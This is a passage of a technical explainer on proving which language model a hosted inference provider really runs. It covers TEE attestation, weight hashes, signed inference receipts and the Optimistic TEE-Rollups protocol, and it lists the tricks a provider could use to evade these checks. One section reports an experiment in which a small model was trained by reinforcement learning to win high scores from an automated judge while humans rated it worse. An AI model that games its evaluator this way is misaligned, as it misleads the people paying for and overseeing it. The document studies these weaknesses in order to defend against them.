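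Imamura has not yet tried this on a language model. The working prototype runs a security scanner on Python code inside an older kind of Intel TEE. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) gives better evidence that auditors can examine large models inside a TEE. It reports a trial by the think tank Pour Demain on Tinfoil's platform, with GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. The auditors used a tool that copies out the model's internal activations. Confidential mode slowed the model by 33.4% with this tool, compared with 6.7% in ordinary serving.

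Most of the extra delay came from the way the tool runs the model. vLLM normally records the hundreds of GPU commands needed for one token and replays them with a single instruction. The tool has to run its own code between those commands, so the CPU has to send them one at a time, and each one takes longer in confidential mode. This delay is tolerable for an occasional audit, and an audit that only runs a benchmark should not incur it.

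### What a weight hash leaves open

Even if the customer has confirmed every byte of the weight file, the operator can change what the server does with it. The table lists changes that a weight hash alone would not detect and the measurements that could cover them.

| Change | How an operator can make it | What a wider measurement can do |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation at load time | An option in the start-up command | Cover the command |
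| Adapter loaded at start-up | An option in the start-up command | Cover the command and the adapter's files |
| Adapter loaded later | A request to the running server | Show that the function is off |
| Different chat template | A server setting | Cover the setting and the template |
| Shorter context or lower-precision cache | Server settings | Cover the settings |
| New weights in memory | An update request or administrator access | Show that the software allows neither |

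Quantisation is probably the most serious of these gaps, because 8-bit copies are hard to detect from their answers. According to vLLM's *Online Quantization*, adding `--quantization fp8_per_tensor` to the start-up command converts a model's 16-bit weights to 8 bits as the server loads them, without changing the files on disk. AMD's *Online quantization guide* describes a similar conversion to a 4-bit format.

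*Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier proposal with a similar name to Imamura's, describes a way to document the conversion. A program in a TEE quantises the model and hashes both versions, so the evidence ties the smaller copy to its original. A provider could use this to sell an 8-bit model openly, with proof of which 16-bit model it came from.

An adapter changes a model's behaviour without changing its main weights. In the common LoRA method, the server adds a correction to a weight matrix W₀:

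W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here A and B are small matrices, r is their shared inner dimension and α controls the strength of the correction. A hash of the file containing W₀ does not cover A, B or α.

vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains that operators can load adapters while the server is running, and even replace one with another of the same name, if they have set an environment variable that allows it. The documentation warns against using this in production outside an isolated and fully trusted environment.

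Leaving out an adapter the customer is paying for is also a downgrade. Hashing the adapter's files does not fully prevent this, because a server can load the right adapter and multiply it by a scale factor of zero. When Li, Ma and Yan tried this on two models, each gave the same answers as it did without the adapter. Their loader therefore also checks the scale factor before attaching the adapter.

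The remaining settings are ordinary server options. An example from Clarifai sets the chat template, the context limit and the precision of the cache (the stored intermediate results for each conversation) separately from the weights. A root hash over the whole model folder covers a template stored there, but the operator can still tell the server to use a different template.

A wider measurement can cover most of these settings. According to Tinfoil's *Configuration reference*, the measured configuration file includes the hash of the container image and the full start-up command. A customer can check whether the command in the file contains a quantisation option or a context limit. Pinning the container image matters too, because the same command could have different effects in another version of vLLM.

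The measurement covers an environment variable's value only if the configuration file gives that value. If the file contains only the variable's name, the value comes from settings outside the file, and the operator can change it without changing the measurement. An operator could list the variable that permits new adapters by name only, but the name would still appear in the public file, so a reviewer who knew what to look for could object.

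Changes in memory are harder to rule out. The TEE keeps the host from writing to protected memory, but software inside the TEE can still replace the weights. SGLang, for example, has a route for loading new weights while it runs, and Rapid7 lists a serious vulnerability in that route. Tinfoil's configuration file specifies which routes accept requests from outside the machine, and whether any container has administrator rights over the whole machine. A reviewer can check that the file allows neither weight updates nor administrator access. This is evidence of what the software permits, but a bug could still give someone access.

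Checking the weights again during use would provide more direct evidence. *AttestLLM* (2025) does this for models on customers' own devices, where most of the model runs outside the TEE. After every f tokens, the system copies k randomly chosen layers into the TEE and checks them for a watermark that the model's owner embedded beforehand. If an attacker has changed one of L layers, and the check always recognises a changed layer, the chance of missing it in n rounds is

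(1 − k/L)ⁿ.

If each round checks 4 of a model's 80 layers at random, it takes 59 rounds to bring the chance of missing a single altered layer below 5%. Replacing the whole model changes every layer, so the first round should detect it. A provider could still swap the model after one round and restore it before the next, and the answers produced in between would look no different from the rest.

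## Tying each answer to the attested model

A customer who has checked the quote and the weight commitment knows that a particular machine loaded the advertised model. The provider can still generate the answers on cheaper machines and use the attested one only to supply quotes. A fresh nonce doesn't prevent this, because the provider can pass the nonce to the attested machine and return a fresh quote.

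A provider can close this gap by ending the customer's encrypted connection inside the attested machine, so no other machine can read the prompt or write the reply. The software inside the machine can instead sign each answer with a key that never leaves the machine. Both methods use the quote's REPORTDATA field.

### Ending the connection inside the machine

In TLS, the encryption protocol behind "https", a valid certificate shows that the customer has reached the provider's domain. A valid quote shows that a protected machine exists somewhere. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that passing both checks is not enough if they authenticate different endpoints. For example, the provider's front server could hold the certificate, decrypt the prompt and forward it to an 8-billion-parameter model.

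To prevent this, the protected machine can put a hash of its public key in REPORTDATA, much as Cohere's system includes a key in its evidence. The customer's program then accepts a connection only if the other end proves that it holds the matching private key, so a cheaper machine that has copied the quote cannot complete the connection.

According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), weak designs put only a nonce in REPORTDATA. An attacker can then open its own connection to the honest machine, obtain a quote and present it to the customer over a separate connection. Stronger designs include the server's certificate in REPORTDATA, so the attack works only if a private key leaks.

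*PRA-TLS* (2026) addresses relay attacks where one program collects the evidence and another serves the customer. Each program derives a secret key that depends on the machine it runs on. The first program encrypts the customer's nonce with its key, and the second tries to decrypt it with its own. If an attacker has relayed the request to a different genuine machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

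Encrypting the connection this way adds little delay. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype in which the customer's program and a protected H100 agree on a key and encrypt every message with it. With a 32-billion-parameter model and prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the protected setup increased response time by just under 1%. The prototype's code has not had a security audit.

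A protected connection is enough for a customer who only wants to know which machine is answering now. But it gives them no evidence to show anyone else, because both ends of a TLS connection hold the same session keys, so the customer could have forged a recording of the session. It also fails when a router has to read the request before choosing a provider, because the customer's connection then ends at the router.

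### A receipt, field by field

An inference receipt solves the first of these problems and helps with the second. When the protected machine starts, its software generates a signing key and has the hardware include the public key in a quote. After that, the software can sign each answer without another hardware quote. In *KNOX*, a system that lets regulators monitor AI agents, a hardware attestation took about 4 milliseconds and a signature with such a key took about 0.1 milliseconds (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026).

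A useful receipt needs at least these fields:

| Field | What the customer compares it with | What the comparison prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Weight hash | The published weight commitment | An answer from a machine that loaded other weights |
| Request hash | A hash of the request they sent | A receipt for an easier question |
| Answer hash | A hash of the answer they received | Splicing, which attaches a genuine receipt to another answer |
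| Nonce | The number they chose | Replay of an old receipt |
| Time | Their own clock | Use of a very old receipt, if the machine's clock is right |
| Link to the quote | The quote, which must contain the signing key | Relay of evidence from a machine that did not answer |

One signature has to cover all the fields. If the machine signed the weight hash and the answer hash separately, a provider could combine the weight hash from one receipt with the answer hash from another.

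*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) specifies the AIR v1 receipt mentioned earlier. It is a work in progress, submitted by an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The receipt has 16 required and two optional fields, one of which is the nonce. Its other fields include the software measurements, a unique receipt number and the running time.

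The customer has to supply the nonce, because a machine that generated its own could prepare receipts in advance. The nonce proves freshness only to the person who chose it, so an auditor who reads the receipt a year later cannot tell whether the nonce was new at the time.

The time field doesn't fully solve the auditor's problem, since the protected software fills it in from the machine's own clock. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, that clock belongs to the host, which may be the party under suspicion. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) instead includes a timestamp from an outside authority in the signed record, which suits decisions that someone may dispute months later.

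The receipt contains a hash of the quote, and the quote contains the receipt's signing key. The hash alone would be useless because quotes are not secret. A provider could generate a key on an ordinary computer, sign false receipts with it and include the hash of an honest machine's quote. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, also cautions that a key supplied in the receipt establishes the receipt's integrity but not who issued it.

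For Intel TDX, Tsyrulnikov gives a formula that fills all 64 bytes of REPORTDATA:

REPORTDATA = SHA-512(label ‖ platform ‖ protocol version ‖ connection key ‖ receipt-signing key ‖ nonce ‖ other platform evidence)

The last item is optional. The formula includes both keys, so one quote can tie the customer's connection and the receipts to the same machine.

### Checking one receipt

Suppose a customer wants Llama 3.3 70B to summarise a contract. Their program opens a session with a new nonce, sends the contract and gets back a summary, a receipt and a quote. It then makes these checks:

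1. It verifies the quote and compares the measurements with those of the reviewed software.
2. It recomputes REPORTDATA from the two public keys and its own nonce. If the result matches the quote, the program has a signing key that it can trust.
3. It checks the receipt's signature with that key before reading any of the fields.
4. It hashes the quote and compares the result with the link in the receipt. It also compares the measurements in the receipt with those in the quote.
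5. It compares the receipt's weight hash and nonce with the expected values, and checks that the time is recent and the receipt number is new.
6. It hashes the contract request and the summary, and compares both results with the receipt.

If all six succeed, the reviewed software signed this summary as the advertised model's answer to this request.

The next day, the customer sends the same contract with a new nonce. This time the provider sends the request to an 8-billion-parameter model, gets a fresh quote from the honest machine, and attaches the previous day's receipt. The signature, weight hash and request hash are correct, but the answer hash is wrong because the smaller model wrote a different summary. If the provider also reuses the old summary, the answer hash matches, but the receipt contains the old nonce and the check fails with the draft's `NONCE_MISMATCH` error.

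The provider could also run the reviewed software on the cheaper machine, as in the earlier example of two identical virtual machines with different models on their disks. That machine can produce its own genuine quote and receipts, but the receipts contain the smaller model's weight hash, so the check returns `MODEL_HASH_MISMATCH`.

The sixth step is easy to overlook because the draft's formal checking procedure only confirms that the request and answer hashes have the right length, and leaves whoever holds the text to compare the hashes against it. A tool that followed only that procedure would not catch a provider that sent the attested machine a one-word prompt with the customer's nonce, then attached the resulting receipt to the smaller model's summary.

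On Intel machines, the receipt's nonce must equal the quote's, so all receipts from a session can share a nonce. A provider could therefore reuse an earlier answer and receipt from the same session if the customer repeated a question. Rejecting reused receipt numbers prevents this.

### How the published designs differ

| Design | What the signature ties together | GPU evidence | Customer's nonce |
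|---|---|---|---|
| AIR (Tsyrulnikov) | Weights, request, answer, measurements, quote | No | Optional |
| KNOX (Duddu and colleagues) | Weights, input, output | Yes | Not in the formula |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | Model, input, system prompt, output | Yes | Yes |

AIR's receipts cover only the CPU side, which is its main weakness for large language models. The draft forbids presenting a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode, so customers have to rely on the measured software's own check of the GPU.

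The implementation also lags behind the specification. Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, has the full check working on Nitro Enclaves. On Intel TDX, including a Google Cloud machine with an H100, its receipts point to an attestation quote generated at start-up, and a separate document ties the signing key to the hardware. The draft does not accept this split as proof that an answer came from a TEE, so the full check does not yet work on the only GPU platform the company has tested.

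KNOX includes the GPU evidence in the signature for each model call:

Sign(H(w, x, y), GPU evidence)

Here w is the model's weights, x the input and y the output. KNOX is designed for agents, which may call several models many times during one task, so a provider could save money by downgrading only some of the calls. To reveal missing or reordered records, KNOX links them in a chain:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ)

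The value mᵢ is a hash of the i-th record. Removing or changing any record alters the final value, which the hardware attests once for the whole run. In the experiments, the added monitoring and signing took less than 1% of the running time. Duddu and colleagues tested whether the system blocked forbidden actions but did not test attempts to swap a model. Their formula has no nonce, so a customer who adapted it for ordinary hosted inference would have to add one, perhaps inside the input.

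*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, which shares two authors with KNOX, lets several parties query private data through one protected model. Its signature for an answer is

Sign(H(π, σ_in, σ_M, y), nonce),

where π is the system prompt, y the output, and σ_in and σ_M earlier signed statements about the input and the model. A second model checks each output for private information, and a third rewrites any output that would reveal some. The system signs those steps separately. Without the extra signatures, a customer who received a rewritten answer would find that it didn't match the main model's receipt.

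The system can also cover several answers with one hardware attestation, using a Merkle tree. With four customers, it hashes each one's question and answer into a leaf, L_A to L_D, and attests the root:

root = H(H(L_A, L_B), H(L_C, L_D))

Customer C computes L_C from their own question and answer. The service supplies L_D and H(L_A, L_B), which are enough to recompute the root. A random value in each leaf keeps C from guessing D's answer by hashing likely candidates. With a thousand customers, each would need ten hashes, or 320 bytes. For an ordinary hosted service, each leaf should also include that customer's nonce.

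Batching matters less if the machine has its own signing key inside the TEE. In the question-answering tests, measurement and attestation added 0.07 to 0.13% to the computation time with hardware attestation, and 0.003 to 0.005% with the TEE key. A provider using such a key can sign each answer separately with almost no extra computation time, so customers don't have to wait for a batch to finish.

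### Routers and rewritten requests

A router may add a system prompt, fill in a default setting or remove a field before it forwards a request. The protected machine then hashes the changed request, and the customer's check fails even though nobody swapped the model. If customers learned to ignore such failures, a dishonest router could make any change without raising suspicion.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signed record of each change to a request or its answer. The customer chooses which parts of the request the signature must cover. The signature can also cover the absence of a field, so that a router cannot add one without detection. A trusted intermediary that rewrites the request signs a statement containing the hashes of the old and new versions, and the customer checks that these statements form an unbroken chain. Intermediaries can document changes to the answer in the same way.

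AEX does not require a TEE, and Guan states that it does not prove which weights ran. A provider could serve the 8-billion-parameter model and sign an accurate AEX record of the request and answer. A record from a dishonest signer proves only that the signer vouched for that request and answer. AEX would still help a customer show that a reseller altered an answer from an honest provider. A provider could also combine AEX with attestation by having the protected machine sign the records.

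Phala's *verify signature*, the documentation for a commercial service that runs models in TEEs, describes using both an attested connection and receipts. The customer's program connects only to a server whose key is covered by the attestation, then fetches a receipt for each answer and compares its hashes with the exact bytes sent and received. The receipt must also record a successful check of the machine behind the gateway. The program can fetch the evidence for that check, verify it and confirm that the answer falls within the period it covers. Customers therefore don't have to trust the gateway to report correctly which machine it used.

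### Streamed answers

Most chat services send an answer in small chunks as the model generates it. A receipt with a hash of the whole answer can only arrive at the end, by which time the customer has read the text or an agent may have acted on it. Phala's hash covers the complete stream in order, including the formatting around each chunk, so a customer's program that saves only the visible text cannot recompute the hash.

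AEX uses a chain of hashes that can support earlier checks. Apart from some fixed labels, it works like this:

h₀ = H(original request hash ‖ final request hash)
hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(i ‖ chunk i))

The signer signs the last value and can also sign intermediate ones. A changed, missing or reordered chunk would alter every later value, so if the signer signs h₅₀ and the connection fails after chunk 60, the customer can still verify the first 50 chunks. The customer also knows that the answer is incomplete. AEX forbids intermediate signatures if an intermediary has rewritten the stream, because the original signer never received the new version.

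In Guan's prototype, checking an answer took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the arrangement. A simulator supplied the answers, so this figure is weak evidence of the delays to expect on a busy commercial service.

### Customers who never check

Receipts don't protect customers who ignore them, and a provider may be able to identify those customers. If customers have to request each receipt separately, a dishonest provider can see who never asks and send only their requests to a weaker model.

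Waiting to save a receipt also risks losing it. NanoGPT, a reseller that passes on receipts from a service called RedPill, advises customers in its *tee verification* documentation to save each receipt as soon as the reply ends. In NanoGPT's tests, the receipts were gone within a day.

A customer with a lot of traffic can save every receipt, together with its quote and the exact request and answer, and fully check a random sample later. The provider then cannot tell which answers the customer will check. If the customer checks a fraction s of all answers and the provider has diverted k of them, the chance of missing every diverted answer is

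(1 − s)ᵏ.

If 1% of answers are checked at random and 300 are diverted, the chance that none of the diverted answers is checked is about 5%. A diverted answer without a valid receipt fails the check even if it is excellent, whereas statistical tests of output text need a difference in quality to detect the diversion.

A missing receipt must also count as a failure, or the provider could leave it out. AEX lets customers require a signature, and a service that cannot supply one should then return an error. Someone who obtains a saved receipt could guess a short answer such as "yes" by hashing likely answers and comparing the results. Adding a secret random value to the hash prevents this, but then only people who know that value can check the hash.

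### What every receipt assumes

A receipt identifies the model behind an answer only if the measured software signs nothing but that model's output. Tsyrulnikov lists the software's honesty as a trust assumption and states that the request and answer hashes do not prove that the model produced that answer to that request.

The same limit applies to sampling settings. Tsyrulnikov suggests that a future version of AIR could include the temperature and random seed. A customer could then reject a receipt that listed the wrong values. But the customer usually couldn't rerun the model to confirm that the software had applied the listed values, because GPU results vary slightly from run to run.

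If the measured program forwarded some prompts to a smaller model and signed the replies as the large model's own, every receipt would still pass all six checks. Receipts therefore depend on source code review as much as quotes do. A reviewer could find a forwarding instruction but would have more trouble spotting a bug that lets an intruder submit other text for signing. Exploiting such a bug would not change the launch measurement.

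## Optimistic TEE-Rollups: attestation backed by audits and penalties

A receipt proves nothing if someone has extracted the chip's signing key or found a bug that makes the measured software sign other text. To deal with such failures, Optimistic TEE-Rollups, which Chan and colleagues at DGrid AI proposed in December 2025, adds random audits and requires the provider to put down a deposit. The provider loses the deposit if an audit or a challenger shows that one of its answers is false.

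The proposal is for inference that customers buy through a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. A smart contract, a program on the blockchain, holds and distributes the money. Running a large language model on the blockchain would be far too expensive, so the provider computes the answers elsewhere and posts them in batches, an arrangement called a rollup. An optimistic rollup accepts the posted results unless someone successfully challenges them within a fixed period, typically seven days. Chan and colleagues add hardware attestation so that customers can use an answer without waiting that long.

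The Optimistic TEE-Rollups paper claims that its central mechanism, Proof of Efficient Attribution, "cryptographically binds execution traces to hardware attestations", but the protocol it specifies does not do this. The hardware signs hashes of the request and the answer, but nothing about the trace, and the record contains no hash of the weights. Backing attestation with audits is still sensible, because an audit can catch a false answer even when the hardware has failed.

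### Proof of Quality and the judge experiment

Chan and colleagues present their protocol as an alternative to paying providers according to how good their answers are, without checking the computation. Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2024) proposed that scheme in *Proof of Quality*, arguing that customers care more about the answer than about how the provider produced it, and that scoring an answer takes far less computation than writing one.

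Several assessors each run a judge, a small language model that reads the request and the answer and outputs a score. Each assessor first publishes the score in encrypted form and reveals the key only when enough scores have arrived, so that nobody can copy. The provider then receives this share of the maximum payment:

χ = exp(−α(U − s̄))

Here U is the highest possible score, s̄ is the average of the assessors' scores, and α controls how steeply an assessor's payment falls as their score moves away from that average.

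Zhang and colleagues argue that a large enough α removes any incentive to use a cheaper model, but that holds only if the judge gives better models clearly higher scores. In their test on 100 questions, Llama 3 70B averaged 7.81 out of 10 and Mistral 7B averaged 7.73. With α = 1, an answer with Mistral's average score would earn 92% as much as one with Llama's. Raising α to 10 would lower this to 45%, but the Llama answer would then earn less than a billionth of the maximum payment.

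Chan and colleagues attacked the scheme more directly. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to get high scores from a fixed judge, and compared it with two ordinary models on 1,000 queries:

| Model | Judge's score | Human score | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.91 | 0.88 | $0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.76 | 0.65 | $0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned for the judge | 0.89 | 0.52 | $0.10 |

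The judge scored the tuned model almost as high as the 70B model, although people rated the tuned model below even the ordinary 8B model. A provider paid according to the judge's scores could cut its costs by 89% and lose hardly any income.

Chan and colleagues call the two judge scores statistically indistinguishable. That may be true of a single answer, but if the spreads they report (0.02 and 0.03) describe individual answers, averages over 1,000 answers would easily separate the models. They also do not describe the human raters or the rating scale.

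The judge, a model called DeBERTa, was probably a poor choice to begin with. That same month, the same six researchers published a paper in favour of Proof of Quality, *Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025). They found a correlation of −0.04 between a smaller DeBERTa judge's scores and the quality of the answers. A judge based on text similarity reached 0.66, but it needs a correct answer to compare against, which a live service does not have.

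DGrid has since trained a better judge. In *PoQ-Judge*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.75 without reference answers, but only 0.20 for summaries. They did not test whether a provider could train a model to inflate this judge's scores.

DGrid's commercial gateway to more than 200 models uses Proof of Quality to look for substituted models, according to *DGrid's AI Routing Experiment* by CertiK, a blockchain security company. CertiK found no public data on what share of live requests DGrid checks, how often it detects a problem or how often it raises a false alarm. CertiK's description of the service, based on data up to July 2026, does not mention Optimistic TEE-Rollups.

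### How the protocol works

1. The customer encrypts the request q with a public key whose private half stays inside the provider's TEE.
2. The program in the TEE decrypts the request, loads the model's weights and computes the answer r.
3. The hardware signs a quote that contains the program's measurement and the string H(q) ‖ H(r) ‖ nonce.
4. The provider publishes the answer, the quote and the measurement. A smart contract checks that the measurement is in a registry of permitted programs. The customer can use the answer straight away, after about half a second by the researchers' estimate.
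5. For each batch of answers, the contract draws a random number. With probability ρ, for which the researchers suggest about 1%, it picks one answer from the batch and demands a zero-knowledge proof of inference for it. If the proof is invalid, the provider loses its deposit.
6. If the contract does not select the batch, a dispute period starts. Challengers can recompute any answer and contest it if they get a different result. They have to put down a deposit too, which discourages frivolous challenges.

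Step 3 needs a small correction to work on Intel TDX. The two 32-byte hashes fill the 64-byte REPORTDATA field and leave no room for the nonce. The program could hash all three values together instead.

### Finding the first disagreement

When a challenger contests an answer, the contract has to decide who is right without running the whole model. *Game of Coding* (2026) explains the usual method with a function of four steps:

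f(x) = f₄(f₃(f₂(f₁(x))))

If two parties start from the same x and end with different results, there must be a first step where their results differ. They agree on the input to that step, so the contract only needs to run that one step to find out who made the error.

In Optimistic TEE-Rollups, the parties to a dispute first find the layer where their results start to differ, then the matrix multiplication within that layer. If the model has 80 layers, they compare hashes of their intermediate values after layer 40. If the hashes match, the disagreement starts later, so they compare again after layer 60, and so on. Seven comparisons are enough to find the layer in a single run of the model. However, the model runs once for every token it writes, so a 500-token answer involves about 40,000 layer computations and the search takes 16 comparisons. The contract, or another verifier that both sides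 trust, then recomputes the disputed multiplication.

*opML* (2024), an earlier optimistic scheme, also searches in stages. The parties first find the large step where they disagree, then the single machine instruction within it. Only the last stage has to run in the slow virtual machine that the contract can check.

This search can wrongly flag an honest provider, because GPUs often get slightly different results from the same computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem with GPU routines that always add numbers in the same order. The customer sends the same job to at least two providers and gets the correct result if at least one is honest. The routines slowed a Llama model with about a billion parameters by around 60% on an A100 GPU, and each job must also run at least twice.

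In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) instead tolerate small differences. They ran four models on four types of GPU to measure how much each operation's result normally varies. A challenger starts a dispute only if a difference exceeds this range. Once the search has narrowed the dispute to one operation, the contract can check the result against a theoretical limit on rounding error. That limit is loose, so the challenger can instead ask a small committee to recompute the operation and vote on whether the result is within the measured range.

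The system added 0.3% to the response time of Qwen3-8B. Yao and colleagues tried to change the predictions of three models with alterations small enough to pass the checks. None of these attacks succeeded against the measured ranges, but up to 2.4% of those on Qwen3-8B succeeded against the theoretical limit. Honest runs on 1,000 inputs raised no false alarms. The tests used 32-bit arithmetic, and those on Qwen3-8B predicted one token at a time, so they are weaker evidence about long answers from a busy 16-bit server.

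Chan and colleagues let a challenger contest any answer that differs at all from its own. They assume settings that make the computation exactly reproducible, but their performance estimates do not include the overhead of those settings.

### What the hardware signs

The quote contains hashes of the request and the answer, the nonce, and the program's measurement, but no record of the intermediate steps. Like any receipt, it is only indirect evidence that the measured program performed the computation. The trace of those steps is used only if somebody starts a dispute.

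The quote does not identify the weights either. The registry lists permitted program measurements for each model, and the program loads the weights after it starts. Chan and colleagues say the registry check ties payment to "the correct model weights". This would be true if every permitted program contained the expected weight hash and rejected weight files that didn't match it, as Tinfoil's Modelwrap ensures, but the protocol does not require that.

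The registry check also has a gap. As the researchers write it, a record τ is valid if

there is an entry (·, Ω) in the registry such that τ.MRENCLAVE ∈ Ω.

MRENCLAVE is the measurement, Ω is the set of measurements permitted for one model, and the dot stands for any model name. A program registered for an 8-billion-parameter model would therefore pass the check even if the customer had ordered the 70-billion-parameter one. This is probably a mistake, because the researchers say elsewhere that the contract would reject such a swap. But the published record does not name the model the customer ordered, so the contract cannot check for a swap.

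Without a weight commitment, the dispute process can fail too. Suppose the provider used a 4-bit copy and the challenger used the original. Their search ends at a multiplication where both had the same input but got different outputs. Each of them multiplied correctly, using a different weight matrix, and the contract cannot tell which matrix was the right one. Yao and colleagues prevent this by having the provider commit to

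H(weight root ‖ graph root ‖ H(x) ‖ H(y) ‖ metadata),

where the graph root is a Merkle root over the model's sequence of operations, x is the input and y the output. Both parties then have to use the committed weights.

*AZR* (Virani, 2026), a later proposal that cites Optimistic TEE-Rollups, adds a weight hash to the data that the hardware signs. The hash comes from a registry because computing it for a 14-gigabyte model takes about 15 seconds, too long to repeat for every request. It is therefore evidence of what the machine loaded only if the program checked the files at start-up. For requests above a certain level of risk, the provider also publishes a Merkle root of the execution trace alongside the attestation, but the hardware does not sign the trace. Virani has not built a complete prototype, and several of the performance figures are projections.

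### Challengers without the prompt

Chan and colleagues' security argument relies heavily on challengers. They put the chance of catching a false answer at close to 100% if at least one honest challenger is watching.

A challenger needs the prompt to recompute an answer, though. The customer encrypted it to the TEE, and the published record contains only the prompt's hash, so an outsider can see the answer but can't check it. The customer has the prompt, but someone who rents a 70-billion-parameter model usually lacks the hardware to run it. The challenger also needs the weights, which rules out challenges to closed models, and the sampling settings and random seed, which are not in the record.

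A challenger must know the prompt to find a wrong answer to dispute. The researchers say that a dispute usually reveals only some intermediate values and not the prompt. That may be true, but the challenger needs the prompt before the dispute begins. One of their cost tables counts the input among the published data. Publishing it would let challengers check answers, but it would also let anyone read the customers' prompts.

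Challengers also need a reason to keep checking. Recomputing an answer takes roughly as much computation as producing it, and challengers earn nothing when the provider is honest. If they stop checking, the provider can start cheating with little risk. Yao and colleagues therefore combine voluntary challenges with random audits, which customers pay for through their fees.

### What the random checks catch

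If challengers cannot do their job, the random zero-knowledge checks are the only remaining protection against a provider with compromised hardware. Chan and colleagues' formulas treat ρ as the chance that a check catches a false answer. In their algorithm, however, ρ is the chance that the contract selects a batch, and it then tests only one of the n answers in it. The chance of catching a single false answer is therefore

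ρ × 1/n = ρ/n.

With ρ = 0.01 and 1,000 answers in a batch, this probability is one in 100,000. It rises to one in 100 only if the provider falsifies the whole batch.

The algorithm also starts a dispute period only for batches that the contract did not select for testing. If a selected batch passes its one test, nobody can challenge its other answers. The protection is therefore weakest for the answers the researchers most want to protect. For an answer that triggers a $1,000 trade, they suggest ρ = 1, which they describe as a full check. If that answer shares a batch with 999 others, the contract tests one of the thousand at random and never allows a dispute, so if the answer were false, it would go undetected 99.9% of the time.

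The reported speed does not match the formula for it either. Chan and colleagues give the average delay as

T_TEE + ρ × T_ZK,

where T_TEE is the time to answer inside the TEE and T_ZK the time to generate a proof. They put T_ZK at more than 1,200 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. At ρ = 0.01, the proofs alone add 0.01 × 1,200 = 12 seconds on average, yet the reported average is 0.8 seconds. A customer might well receive a provisional answer in 0.8 seconds, but the average with proofs included would be at least 15 times as long. Testing one answer per selected batch reduces the average proving time to 12/n seconds per answer, but the chance of catching a particular false answer falls by the same factor.

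The cost estimate has the same problem. The reported $0.07 per query consists of 5 cents to publish the data and 2 cents to check the hardware's signature. Checking a zero-knowledge proof on the blockchain costs $45 by the researchers' estimate, so checking 1% of answers individually would add an average of 45 cents per query. At the costs in the judge experiment, a 1,000-token answer from the 70B model costs 0.09 cents to produce, so even 7 cents for verification would be almost 80 times the cost of inference. Providers would have to spread the cost of each blockchain transaction over many answers.

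All the performance figures come from simulated H100s rather than real protected GPUs. The researchers assumed a slowdown of 15 to 20%, based on theoretical figures from Nvidia. That assumption contradicts their claim of 99% of normal throughput, because a 15% increase in running time alone lowers throughput to 87%.

### How large the deposit has to be

Chan and colleagues calculate a cheating provider's expected profit as

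(1 − P)(R − C_small) − P × L,

where P is the chance of getting caught, R the customer's fee, C_small the cost of running the cheaper model and L the deposit that the provider loses. They want this to be negative, which requires

L > (R − C_small) × (1 − P)/P.

Suppose there are no challengers, ρ is 0.01 and the provider falsifies one answer. In a batch of 1, P is 0.01, so the deposit has to be 99 times the profit from an undetected false answer. In a batch of 1,000, P is 0.00001 and the deposit has to be 99,999 times that profit.

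But a provider deciding whether to cheat compares the expected profit with what it would earn honestly, R − C_large, not with zero. Cheating pays less than honest service if

L > (C_large − C_small)/P − (R − C_small).

For a 1,000-token answer, the costs from the judge experiment are 0.09 cents for the 70B model and 0.01 cents for the 8B model. If the customer pays 0.1 cents, the two conditions give these deposits:

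| | Batch of 1 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching the false answer | 1% | 0.001% |
| Deposit that makes cheating unprofitable | 8.9 cents | about $90 |
| Deposit that makes cheating less profitable than honest service | 7.9 cents | about $80 |

The researchers' condition is stricter than necessary in this example because honest service makes a profit. It is too weak if the provider sells below cost, perhaps to attract customers. At a fee of 0.05 cents, honest service loses 0.04 cents per answer. A deposit that gave cheating an expected loss of 0.01 cents would satisfy the condition, but the provider would still lose less by cheating.

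An $80 deposit is affordable, so random checks could deter an ordinary downgrade even without challengers. However, the deposit has to cover all the provider's unsettled work. A provider with 1,000 unsettled batches of 1,000 answers could save about $800 by downgrading all of them. It would almost certainly get caught, but the $80 it lost would be only about a tenth of what it saved.

The deposit must be much larger if a false answer can earn the provider more than it saves in computing costs. If the answer controls a trade and falsifying it is worth $1,000, the deposit has to be about $100,000 for a batch of 1 and $100 million for a batch of 1,000.

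### Repairs

The most important repair is to tie the attestation to specific weights. The measured program should hash the weights once as it loads them and refuse any that do not match the registry. It should then sign the weight hash together with the request, the answer, the customer's nonce, the sampling settings and a Merkle root of the execution trace. The contract should compare the weight hash and the measurement with the registry entry for the model the customer ordered. The attestation would then cover the trace, and both sides in a dispute would have to start from the same weights. The provider would need extra time to record and hash intermediate values.

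The contract should select each answer for checking with probability ρ, and only after the provider has published it. It should also allow disputes about every batch, including batches from which no answer was checked. Zero-knowledge proofs take too much time and computation for frequent use here, so most audits would have to recompute the answer, either with reproducible routines like those in Verde or with tolerances like those in TAO.

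Auditors could receive the prompts without making them public if they also ran their checks inside TEEs. The customer's program would check the quote from the auditor's machine, then encrypt the prompt to that machine. The auditor should use chips from a different manufacturer, since a flaw in the provider's hardware might otherwise affect the audit. Chan and colleagues mention combining several TEEs as future work, for a similar reason. However, a second machine could now leak the prompt.

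For the penalty, Yao and colleagues give a rule that also allows for mistakes:

penalty > (C_large − C_small)/(d − ε)

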